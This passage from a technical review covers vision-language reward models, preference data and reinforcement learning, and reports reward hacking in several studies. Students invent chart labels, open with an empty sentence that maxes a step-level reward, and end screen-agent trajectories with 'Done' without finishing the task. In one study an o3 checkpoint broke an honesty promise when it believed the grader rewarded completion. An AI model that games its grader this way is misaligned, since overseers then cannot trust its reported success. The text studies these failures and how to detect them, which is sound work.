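| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered the reward model's score by only 1.2 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for removing them only from testing.

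The text cues did not carry over well to other datasets. When Li and colleagues tested each reward model on the two datasets it had not been trained on, average accuracy over the six combinations was 68.1%, compared with 91.4% on familiar data. The model trained on POVID ranked every POVID pair correctly but only 47.8% of RLHF-V pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Length may be one reason, since the preferred answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, but it cannot be the only one, because text-only models remained highly accurate on test pairs balanced for length. The hallucinations added in POVID often describe things the question didn't ask about, so a model can learn to mark down irrelevant detail without checking whether it is true.

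To find out whether these cues caused the failures, the team split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only reward model ranked each pair correctly. The reward model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. A gap that large suggests both models were using much the same cues, though some of those pairs may simply be hard.

### Reweighting the pairs

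Li and colleagues' correction trains two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. The text-only copy shows which pairs the text can settle. If L is a pair's loss in the copy with images and L_t its loss in the text-only copy, the pair's weight in training the copy with images is

```
weight = L_t / (L + L_t)
```

Suppose two pairs both have a loss of 0.3 with the image. If the text-only loss is 0.1 for one and 1.5 for the other, their weights are 0.25 and 0.83. The second pair counts more than three times as much because the text-only copy cannot solve it. A pair with equal losses still gets a weight of 0.5, so the method doesn't discard easy pairs. After training, the developer deletes the text-only copy, so running the reward model takes no more compute than before.

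The correction raised average accuracy over the six unfamiliar settings from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. Models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained less, 6.4 and 6.8 points. Reweighting can only emphasise pairs that the dataset already contains, which may be why a gap of nearly 12 points remained between familiar and unfamiliar data.

The team also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to questions from other benchmarks, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answers. On MM-Vet, a broad test of visual skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. Choosing with the standard RLHF-V reward model lowered the score to 39.9, while choosing with the corrected reward model raised it to 44.5.

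### A simple check and its limits

A developer can run the same test on any reward model by scoring the held-out pairs with and without their images. Suppose the model ranks 80% of the pairs correctly with the images and 78% without them. Guessing would get 50%, so the model keeps 28 of its 30 points above chance without the images, and the test shows little use of them. Even the two-point difference may be noise, since with 1,000 pairs, if adding the images corrects 70 rankings and makes 50 wrong, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points.

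The result does not prove that the reward model cannot use images, because the pairs may be easy to judge without them. If a rejected answer contradicts itself or claims that a dog has six legs, a careful reader can reject it without seeing the picture. *Same Reward, Different Skills*, an October 2026 study of RL on images, uses grey images in testing to find out what a model uses, and in training to find out what it learned from. Training on grey images recovered much of the gain from real ones on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, but essentially none on the study's own task, so a high score without images can reflect the data as much as the model.

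Pairs that cannot be solved from the text alone provide a clearer test. In the chart example, the developer can render a second chart with the Q2 and Q3 bars swapped and keep the question and both answers the same. "Q2" is then right for one chart and wrong for the other. A reward model that ignores the image prefers the same answer both times and gets exactly half of these pairs right, so accuracy reliably above 50% must come from using the image.

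General-purpose judges often give high scores even when the image is black, and they also make little use of the image when comparing two answers. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on 66.5% of pairs in one benchmark with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six judges and two benchmarks, the image never added more than about four points. The judges tended to choose the more informative answer. GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate when that answer was the wrong one, and still about 45 points less accurate after the team equalised the lengths. The judges often answered correctly when asked the question directly, so many of their mistakes did not come from an inability to see. Having the judge write a corrected answer before comparing both candidates with it improved results by up to 9.8%.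 The models tested are no longer current, but newer ones need the same test.

### Where the two answers come from

Yang and colleagues divide the usual methods of making preference pairs into three kinds. A developer can add errors to a good answer, have an expert correct the student's answer, or sample two answers from the student and have a judge choose between them. Only the last method makes "on-policy" pairs, in which the student is likely to produce both answers.

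Suppose an expert's answer has a log-probability of −100 under the student, and β in the DPO formula is 0.1. If training raises that log-probability to −60 and leaves the rejected answer's unchanged, the margin m is 4 and the DPO gradient is almost zero. The expert's answer is now about 10^17 times as likely, but its probability is still around 10^−26.

Yang and colleagues' experiment supports a weaker version of their conclusion that DPO can never learn a strictly off-policy answer. The conclusion is too strong as a practical claim, because any long answer has a tiny total probability, and a student can learn to avoid an error without reproducing the expert's wording. In the experiment, they had GPT-4V correct the student's answers with as few changes as possible, then fine-tuned the student on the corrected and reference answers before running DPO. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B,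 including their retests of three earlier methods. The hallucination columns give the percentage of responses with a hallucination, and coverage is the percentage of the objects in the image that the student mentions.

| Method | Hallucinations, Object HalBench | Hallucinations, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| Errors added to good answers (POVID) | 50.7 | 34.3 | 51.3 |
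| Corrected answers (HA-DPO) | 54.0 | 35.6 | 52.1 |
| Both answers from the student (RLAIF-V) | 16.0 | 16.2 | 50.4 |
| New corrections, DPO only | 23.0 | 22.6 | 48.0 |
| New corrections, fine-tuning, then DPO | 13.0 | 11.6 | 47.9 |

The last two rows are the best evidence of the effect of on-policy answers because they use the same 4,800 samples, while the earlier methods also differ in their data and judges. Fine-tuning first roughly halved the hallucination rates. The fall in coverage shows that the student also became more cautious. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, it said "yes" less often, and its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

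Deliberate errors can be made more realistic. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the student add false sentences to its own description without seeing the image. These sentences mentioned objects that often appear alongside those already described, and most were placed towards the end, where hallucinations are common. The share of hallucinated responses on Object HalBench fell from 51.0% to 38.1%, and to 23.2% with more images. However, each false sentence began with a template such as "A dog appears", which the student can learn to avoid as a text cue.

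### What the judge compares

When both answers are sampled from the student, the preferred one still has to be chosen. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to split each answer into separate claims and a vision-language model to check each claim as a yes-or-no question. The answer with fewer false claims was preferred. People agreed with 96.7% of these preferences, counting ties as agreement, compared with 66.7% when the judge gave each answer a single overall score. On Object HalBench, the student trained with claim checking hallucinated in 20.6% of responses, while the one trained with overall scores did so in 53.1%, barely below the untrained model's 54.5%.

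The full RLAIF-V method, with four rounds of fresh preference pairs, reached a hallucination rate of 10.5%. Yang and colleagues measured 16.0% for RLAIF-V on the same benchmark, and Lu and colleagues list 20.8%, so hallucination rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. Even with a perfect judge, DPO hardly corrects false claims that appear in both answers in a pair.

On-policy pairs can also make a student worse. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built pairs from 32 answers per question sampled from Qwen3-VL-30B. Selecting pairs by final outcome lowered the average score on three tests of diagrams, charts and reasoning from 81.1 to 75.8, while scoring each answer against a checklist written for that question raised it to 82.7. The experiment does not isolate the cause of the drop, but a model can misread a chart and still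 reach the correct answer, and selecting by outcome would then reward the misreading.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, studied this problem in models that write out their reasoning. They compared ordinary DPO with a version in which both answers in a pair had the same reasoning and differed only in their conclusions. The two gave similar hallucination rates, so preferences between whole responses had apparently taught the model little about its reasoning. The reasoning still contained more hallucinations than the final answers.

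Their remedy keeps DPO and adds a second comparison, in which the answer a_w stays the same and the reasoning changes from good (c_w) to corrupted (c_l):

```
m_R = β log[ π(a_w|v,q,c_w)/π_ref(a_w|v,q,c_w) ] − β log[ π(a_w|v,q,c_l)/π_ref(a_w|v,q,c_l) ]
total loss = − log σ(m) − 0.1 log σ(m_R)
```

The added term rewards the model for assigning a higher probability to the correct answer after good reasoning than after bad reasoning. The table gives the percentage of Object HalBench responses that contain a hallucinated object for four 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. The middle column gives the results for Yang and colleagues' method.

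| Model | Before | DPO on whole responses | With the reasoning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

With 300 images per test, each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the last model's improvement over ordinary DPO could be chance. The corrupted reasoning also has its own text cue, because Kong and colleagues made it by deleting the 20% of tokens that depended most on the image. The deletions can leave broken sentences, and the model may partly have learned to penalize those.

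### Choices when building pairs

Sampling both answers from the current student with the same prompt and settings is the safest starting point because it matches their style. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also dropped pairs with very short preferred answers until the average difference in length was less than one word. When they replaced the preferred answers with human-written ones, hallucinations on Object HalBench rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, although the human answers were more accurate. Before training on a new set of pairs, a developer can train a small text-only reward model on it. If that model ranks 85% of held-out pairs correctly, reading the pairs it is most confident about may reveal the text cue it relies on.

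Some pairs should differ only in a visual detail. *Learning More from Less* (2026) describes a method that slightly alters charts and trains the model on two comparisons. The first teaches it to prefer the true answer over the one that would fit the altered chart. The second makes the true answer more likely with the original chart than with the altered one. Yang and colleagues used a similar comparison between intact and partly masked images, and without it the share of hallucinated objects on AMBER rose from 2.2% to 5.1%. But *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) points out that the normalizing term Z depends on the image, so it doesn't cancel in comparisons across images, and what remains shifts the target by an unknown amount for each pair. This can be avoided by comparing two answers, such as "Q2" and "Q3", separately on each of two charts. Because the correct answer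 differs between the charts, any fixed preference for one answer helps on one chart and hurts on the other.

The altered images should not always support the rejected answer. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), the preferred answer in 1,834 pairs was a known fact, and the rejected one came from a misleading passage shown as an image. DPO made the model follow misleading images less, but in one of the two input orders it also strengthened the model's existing bias towards text. A developer who wants the student to read the chart needs many pairs in which the image is right and the plausible guess is wrong.

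Several judges, like several verifiers, help only if they make different mistakes. Yu, Hong and colleagues had several models draft each checklist and then merged the drafts, because a single model might misread the same kind of image every time. They also ran the judge three times and took the median score for each item, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

Finally, the test set should include pairs from a source not used in training, preferably in a different question format. When Wu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned judge on a new format, it lost its advantage on image-text matching as well as safety, scoring 55.8 against the untrained model's 59.4. If accuracy is high on familiar pairs but low on the new source, adding more training pairs of the familiar kind is unlikely to help. When Li and colleagues increased the VLFeedback training set from 3,000 to 79,000 instructions,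 average accuracy on the other two datasets rose only from 78.8% to 79.3%.

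## Running reinforcement learning against an imperfect reward

A reward model that ranks 90% of a fixed set of answers correctly can still be a poor reward for training, because the student keeps generating new answers during RL. If one kind of wrong answer scores well, the student will produce it more often, even if it was rare at the start.

### How a wrong answer gets the same push as a right one

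Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer if the answer's advantage, A_i, is positive and lowers it if A_i is negative, in proportion to the size of A_i. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

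Suppose the prompt includes a chart with no printed values and asks which quarter had the highest sales and why. A judge gives a reward of 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to any other.

| Answer | Number in the group | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Q2, because its bar is the tallest" | 2 | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| "Q3, because its label reads 410" | 2 | No | 1 | +1 |
| Other wrong answers | 4 | No | 0 | −1 |

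The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right answers and the two with an invented label get the same advantage. The update reinforces inventing labels as much as it reinforces comparing bars.

The push can be even stronger on prompts that the student cannot yet solve. If all eight answers are wrong and the judge accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small bonuses. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but the judge adds 0.2 to the four that cite invented evidence. The standard deviation is then 0.1, so those four again get +1 and the other four get −1. All-correct groups like this become more common as the student improves.

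Most RL runs keep the penalty β for drifting from the reference model, so the equation behind DPO, rearranged, gives the best possible student:

```
π(y|v,q) ∝ π_ref(y|v,q) · exp( r(v,q,y) / β )
```

If β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 for invented evidence multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. Invented evidence that began in 5% of answers would then appear in 28% at the optimum. If β is 0.04, the factor is 148 and the share rises to 89%. A real run may stop well short of this optimum, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes small bonuses count for more than the formula implies.

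Judging errors also affect RL differently from SFT, where a wrong answer becomes the student's most likely answer only if it outnumbers the right one. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and a random 30% of wrong ones, right answers still get a higher average reward, so RL favours them. But if the judge accepts one particular kind of wrong answer 97% of the time, that kind gets the highest average reward, however rare it was. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears in about one in every 125 groups of eight, which is often enough for training to reinforce it.

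### Three rewards for one task

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. In the main task, the model saw an image with a request, which it had to answer if harmless and refuse if risky. Each model went through SFT on 2,439 examples and then GRPO on 649, with eight answers per prompt and β set to 0.04.

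The first reward, called outcome-only, checked for a refusal phrase and compared the result with the example's label.

| Label | Model refuses | Model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The model isn't given the label, so it can mistakenly refuse a harmless example or answer a risky one. Refusing has the higher expected reward when the probability of risk is above one in three. In the training set, 234 of the 649 examples (36%) were risky, so a model that ignored the images and refused everything would average +0.12, while one that answered everything would average −0.12. All the rewards for this task also subtracted 0.01 per word. This lowers the threshold to 23% when the choice is between an eight-word refusal and a 100-word answer. On a plainly harmless image, it also gives a short, useless reply a higher reward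 than a detailed one.

The second reward, called answer-aware, scaled these scores down and added up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. It also stopped rewarding refusals on ambiguous examples. The third reward added a keyword check of visual evidence.

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the "oracle" that decided which answers were hacking. The label covered needless refusals, generic replies and answers that looked safe without doing the task. From these labels the team calculated two rates:

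```
reward hacking rate         = P( RL answer is hacking )
newly rewarded failure rate = P( RL answer is hacking | it earns more reward than the SFT answer )
```

Suppose 500 of 1,000 RL answers earn more reward than the SFT model's answers did, and that 300 of the 1,000 are hacking, including 200 of those 500. The hacking rate is then 30% overall and 40% among the answers that gained reward. Yao and colleagues found this pattern at 2 and 32 billion parameters under both of the first two rewards, and conclude that RL was creating new failures. The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't account for whether the SFT answer was also hacking. If the SFT model refused needlessly at length and the RL model does so briefly, the shorter refusal would count as a new failure. Restricting the second rate to questions that the SFT model answered acceptably would fix this.

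The next table gives the results, in per cent, on examples with clear labels. The last column is the share of RL answers that the oracle scored lower than the SFT model's answer to the same question.

| Parameters | Hacking, outcome-only | Hacking, answer-aware | Hacking, with keyword evidence | Worse than before, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 | 40.0 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 35.3 |
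| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 41.7 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 26.4 |

Larger models hacked less under every reward. However, under the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than before RL, three times the share labelled as hacking. The length penalty encouraged shorter, vaguer answers, which can be worse without being needless refusals. Some of the 54.9% may be noise, since any drop in score counts and the team did not measure how often two samples from an unchanged model would differ in score. But noise cannot explain all of it, because the average score also fell by 0.64 on a ten-point scale.

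With the answer-aware reward, average scores rose slightly at every size, but at least a quarter of the answers got worse.

The oracle limits how much these figures can show. It belongs to the same model family as the students, and the team did not check its judgments against people's at scale. It was also given a reference answer when judging, and the answer-aware reward was higher for responses that used a reference answer's words. Another Qwen model wrote the references used in training. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a closer match to wording that the oracle scores highly.

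Adding ambiguous examples to both training and testing raised the hacking rates further. The smallest model's rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer-aware one. The outcome-only reward gave credit for refusing ambiguous requests, which easily explains the first increase. The second is harder to explain because the answer-aware reward slightly penalised such refusals. Yao and colleagues attribute the increases to reward design rather than difficult data, but the test questions changed along with the training data, so the experiment cannot separate the two.

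### Paying for visual evidence

The third reward compared each answer with a list of things visible in the image, about 19 per image on average. It went up when the answer named items on the list and down for words that were in neither the list nor the reference answer. Under its formula, naming one item out of 19 adds 0.17, close to the 0.2 bonus in the earlier example, and naming four adds 0.34. Each extra word subtracts only 0.01. A model can get the bonus by adding "the image shows a table and a cup" to an answer that has nothing to do with either.

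The keyword check raised hacking by 2.2 to 3.4 points at all four sizes. With 320 test questions, each difference is about the size of its standard error, so none is convincing alone. But because hacking rose at every size, a small harmful effect is likely. At the least, the more elaborate reward brought no benefit.

In a separate task, answering questions about charts, Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B during training to judge whether the answer's claims matched the image. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable and hurts when it isn't. They describe the comparison as changing only the verifier, but the task changed too. Qwen3-VL-235B was also the oracle, so the chart model was trained to score well with the same model that later graded it. A proper comparison would run both verifiers on the same charts and have people or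 a third model grade the answers.

On the chart task, a reward that checked only the answer's format rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times where it started.

### Does the choice of algorithm help?

To compare algorithms, the same team used a deliberately absurd reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for a near match, and −1 for almost everything else. GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% for models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The rate was 67% to 68% for RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in the group. For DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a different clipping rule, the rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion.

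Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward is doubtful, because its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. The arithmetic supports them for the reward in this test. If one answer in eight earns +5 and the rest −1, that answer's advantage is 6 under plain RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. But GRPO gives small bonuses a larger advantage than RLOO does. If all eight answers are correct and four get an extra 0.2, the advantage of those four is 0.11 under plain RLOO and 1 under GRPO. A production reward is more likely to contain a small unnoticed bonus than a large reward for one sentence, so this test is weak evidence that GRPO is safer in general.

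### When a video model stops using the order of events

A visual shortcut can form within a few training steps. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on questions about videos and tested it during training on 640 separate multiple-choice questions about the order of events. The model answered each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. The visual-hacking score is the share of answers that stayed the same, so a high score means that frame order made little difference.

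Without any countermeasure, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, then rose to about 0.91 by around step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. Three-quarters of the answers were already insensitive to order before the rise, so RL strengthened an existing tendency.

Xu then added a penalty to the reward:

```
r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh
```

Here a is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 for the required format, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling. The final score fell from 0.91 at λ = 0 to 0.67 at λ = 1 and 0.48 at λ = 2. Xu calls this a dose response and argues that the penalty removes the accuracy gained through the shortcut, leaving a core of answers based on the video.

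Accuracy fell too, from 0.82 to 0.61 and 0.55, perhaps because the formula penalizes some correct answers. A question such as "What does the man do after opening the fridge?" may be answerable from a single frame that shows him drinking milk. A model that interprets that frame correctly gives the same correct answer after shuffling, so the penalty applies. The student then earns more for a wrong answer in the right format, which gets 0.1, than for the correct answer, which gets 0 with λ at 1 and −1 with λ at 2.

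Xu's averages make it possible to work out what happened to the answers.

| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, same after shuffling | 78% | 47% | 38% |
| Correct, different after shuffling | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Wrong, same after shuffling | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong, different after shuffling | 5% | 19% | 35% |

From the first column to the last, the share of answers that depend on frame order rose by 43 points, 13 from correct answers and 30 from wrong ones. With the strongest penalty, about a third of the order-dependent answers were correct, compared with a fifth for random guessing among five options. Some of the students' answers may now really rely on the sequence of events, but most of the fall in the visual-hacking score came with wrong answers, so the score cannot be the only measure of success.

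Shuffling also leaves every frame intact, so a model that ignores frame order may still be using the details of individual frames. Testing whether it has stopped using the video at all requires replacing the frames with blank ones or with another video.

The timing of the penalty also seemed to matter. Xu trained checkpoints from the unpenalised run for 50 more steps with λ at 1. Starting from a checkpoint before the jump brought the score down to 0.60. Starting during the jump gave about 0.74 to 0.78, and starting after it left the score between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervention.

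Another of Xu's runs complicates that conclusion. It had the same penalty from the first step, yet its score still climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67 over 150 steps. The early penalty did not prevent the shortcut, but the shortcut partly reversed after it had formed. The late intervention may have needed more than 50 steps. Early correction is a sensible default, but the evidence for a fixed window is thin because each penalised setting had only one run, on one model.

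A safer reward would use pairs of videos whose correct answers differ, such as a clip of a door opening and the same clip reversed, and give credit only when the student gets both right. Questions that don't depend on order would keep their ordinary reward.

### Rewards for each step of the reasoning

A final-answer reward says nothing about where a long solution went wrong. Process reward models address this by scoring each step. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a model estimates the probability q that step z_t is correct given the problem x and the steps so far, and the student can receive

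```
r_t = log q( z_t is correct | x, z_1 … z_t )
```

This reward is never positive, so if training adds it up over the steps, an extra step can lower the total but never raise it. Ten useful steps, each with a probability of 95%, total −0.51, while one empty sentence with a probability of 99.9% totals −0.001. Training therefore favors the empty sentence unless the reward for a correct final answer is large enough to make up the difference.

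Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, observed an actual student finding a similar solution. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter text model on competition mathematics with GRPO, using only a process reward. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward model, each response received the score of its worst step. Within 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The student had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

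With a second reward model, Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see what had improved, the team had another model rephrase the student's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 for the original student, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 for the trained one's rephrased solutions. The 0.169 lost in rephrasing, 43% of the total gain, came from style. The other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, because the test changed only the wording. These problems were very hard for a model of this size, so a stronger student might also have learned some mathematics.

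An audit before training would probably have missed the problem. Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that style has little effect on them. But RL pushed the student towards unusual text that the audit didn't include. Tiwari and colleagues recommend doing a trial RL run before using a process reward, and combining step scores with a check of the final answer.

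Other process rewards have failed in similar ways. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that matched human ones. Late in training, the model repeated the same critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes steps that the reward model rates as sound but that have no connection to the final answer.

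*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that a model's attention to the image falls as its reasoning gets longer, eventually to negligible levels. If the student misreads a chart's bar in the first sentence, later steps build on the misreading without going back to the chart. Showing the model the image again at intervals improved on ordinary reasoning by about 1.5%.

*Remember-R1* (2026) instead adds three process rewards: one for mentioning annotated visual keywords, one for continuing to attend to the image in later steps, and one for attending to the regions relevant to the question. The first resembles the keyword check that seemed to do harm in the safety task. The other two reward attention to the image, but attending to something doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. A model can attend to a bar in a chart and ignore its height, or it can read all the bars correctly at the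 start and not need to look again. A more direct test of use is to change the bar and see whether the model's conclusion changes.

### Screen agents and wrongly scored trajectories

A model that operates a computer produces a trajectory, a sequence of screenshots and actions. When the reward in GRPO depends only on the final result, every action in the trajectory gets the same advantage. For example, an agent might take 25 actions to export a spreadsheet, but close the window without saving. If the judge wrongly accepts the result, the update reinforces all 25 actions, including the click that closed the window.

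Such mistakes are common because screenshots show only part of the computer's state. A closed export window, for example, doesn't show whether the file exists or has the right contents. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes verifiers that inspect the computer themselves after the agent has finished, but notes that they can waste effort on checks when the recording is already sufficient. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), letting the verifier run read-only checks raised its accuracy on a set of desktop tasks from 84.7% to 92.9%.

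A larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *VeriCUA* (2026) found that judges given instructions but no special training agreed with the true outcome about 68% to 70% of the time, across models ranging from 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. A judge trained with RL to choose which checks to make did better, and using it to supply the reward raised the agent's success rate by 3.21 points overall and by 5.40 points on unfamiliar tasks involving several applications.

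Even a fairly accurate judge can pass many failures when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose the agent completes 20% of its tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures. In every 100 attempts, it then accepts 18 successes and 24 failures, so 57% of the rewarded trajectories failed. If the false acceptances are random, training still moves towards success, because a success is three times as likely to be rewarded as a failure. But if the judge nearly always accepts a trajectory that ends with a "Done" message, the agent can learn to send that message without completing the task. Where possible, a program should check the result directly, for example by opening the exported file and comparing its cells with the expected values.

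### Models that learn what the grader wants

Each fault described so far, such as an invented label or an empty opening sentence, has been specific to one reward. A student could also learn a more general strategy, which is to work out what its grader rewards and produce that. Repairing one reward would not remove this strategy, because the student would search for another weakness.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. If the copies' behavior then differs in the way their graders would prefer, the model is following its beliefs about the grader.

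The team applied this to checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

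*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, but did not find it. The amount and kind of RL may explain the difference, but only two model families have been tested for whether the effect grows during training, which is too few to tell how general it is. The promise-breaking and coding tests also involve no images.

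*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason for the growth. In its mathematical model, a trick that works only on charts is reinforced only by chart prompts, while the habit of thinking about the grader is reinforced wherever it raises the reward, and it can transfer to other tasks. More varied training therefore favours the general habit, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. The model makes several unrealistic assumptions, which its author acknowledges, and its results are hypotheses to test. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues go further. They present a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and they test it on real RL runs. A multimodal pipeline that uses one judge for charts, documents, videos and screens would create the conditions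 that the simpler model describes, since anything that raises that judge's scores is rewarded on every task.

A model's ability to predict what a flawed grader will accept may be an early warning of reward hacking. In the environment studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only once direct questions showed that the model could make such predictions. A developer can test for this ability by asking successive checkpoints which of two wrong answers the grader would pass. A rising score is a good reason to inspect more answers, though it doesn't prove that the model is exploiting the grader.

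### Monitoring a run and deciding when to stop

Developers can find some faults in the reward before training starts. They can calculate the average reward for a few useless strategies, such as refusing everything, writing one vague sentence or listing the objects in the image. If any of these gets a higher reward than the starting model, the reward needs fixing. They should also check that no wrong answer gets a higher reward than a right one, which would have exposed the problem with Xu's penalty. Next, they can sample 64 answers to each of 100 prompts and read the wrong answers with the highest rewards. A short RL run on a small model can then reveal faults they missed when reading.

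During the main run, the developer needs a separate set of about 500 prompts whose answers people or programs have checked. Some should come in pairs, such as two charts with the tallest bar in different places. Neither the training reward nor its judge should be used to grade this set. The developer should test the model on it often at first, perhaps every four steps, because the video shortcut formed in about eight. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, though no study has tested them.

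| What to track | When to pause the run |
|---|---|
| Reward and independently graded accuracy | Reward rises at two checks in a row while accuracy falls by more than two standard errors |
| Paired images or videos | The share of pairs with both answers right falls by more than two standard errors, even if overall accuracy rises |
| Failures among answers that gained reward | Their failure rate exceeds that of all answers at two checks in a row |
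| Form of the answers | Typical length changes by half, refusals of harmless requests double, or one stock sentence opens a fifth of the answers |
| The 50 answers with the highest rewards | A person finds five that are wrong in the same way |

Comparing answers to the same prompts before and after the update makes small changes easier to detect. If 40 of 500 answers have become wrong and 20 have become right, accuracy has fallen by 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is enough to justify pausing training.

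After pausing a run, the developer should read the answers, since length can also rise because the student has learned to show useful work. If the reward is at fault, the developer can correct it and resume from the last checkpoint before the signal appeared. Continuing from the latest checkpoint with an added penalty is riskier, because the late penalty achieved little in 50 steps on video. Raising β is only a stopgap. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the multiplier on the invented-evidence habit from 7.4 to 2.7, but also holds back the useful changes. If the developer can't correct the reward, the run should end at the last good checkpoint, even if the reward could still rise.

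## Keeping test material out of training and measuring what leaked

Checks on a training run mean little if the model has trained on the test questions. Developers can let test items in without noticing, because public datasets contain material copied from one another. *OmniMoE-VL* (2026) describes a training set merged from four public collections, in which screening found test examples under other dataset entries and file paths. Synthetic data can also leak test items, because a generator exposed to a test item can produce new versions of it.

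### How a test item gets into the data

Suppose a benchmark contains a bar chart of quarterly sales, the question "Which quarter had the highest sales?" and the answer "Q2". The table shows how a search for identical text and a search for similar images would each handle five kinds of training record.

| Training record | Text search | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| Same chart, question about the axis title | Misses it | Finds it |
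| Different chart, same question | Flags it, usually wrongly | Ignores it |
| Same chart, same question | Finds it | Finds it |
| Cropped copy of the chart, reworded question | Misses it | Finds it if the threshold is loose enough |
| Same sales figures redrawn in another style, reworded question | Misses it | Usually misses it |

If a test question asks when sales peaked in a chart of quarterly sales, a text search alone flags many harmless records, because the same question suits any such chart. An image search alone can't distinguish a record with a question about the chart's axis title from one with a caption saying that sales peaked in Q2, although only the caption gives away the answer. It is better to combine the searches and remove a record if its image matches and its text asks the same question or states the answer. Two charts drawn from one template can still look almost identical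 and carry the same question but have different values, so telling them apart requires comparing the values.

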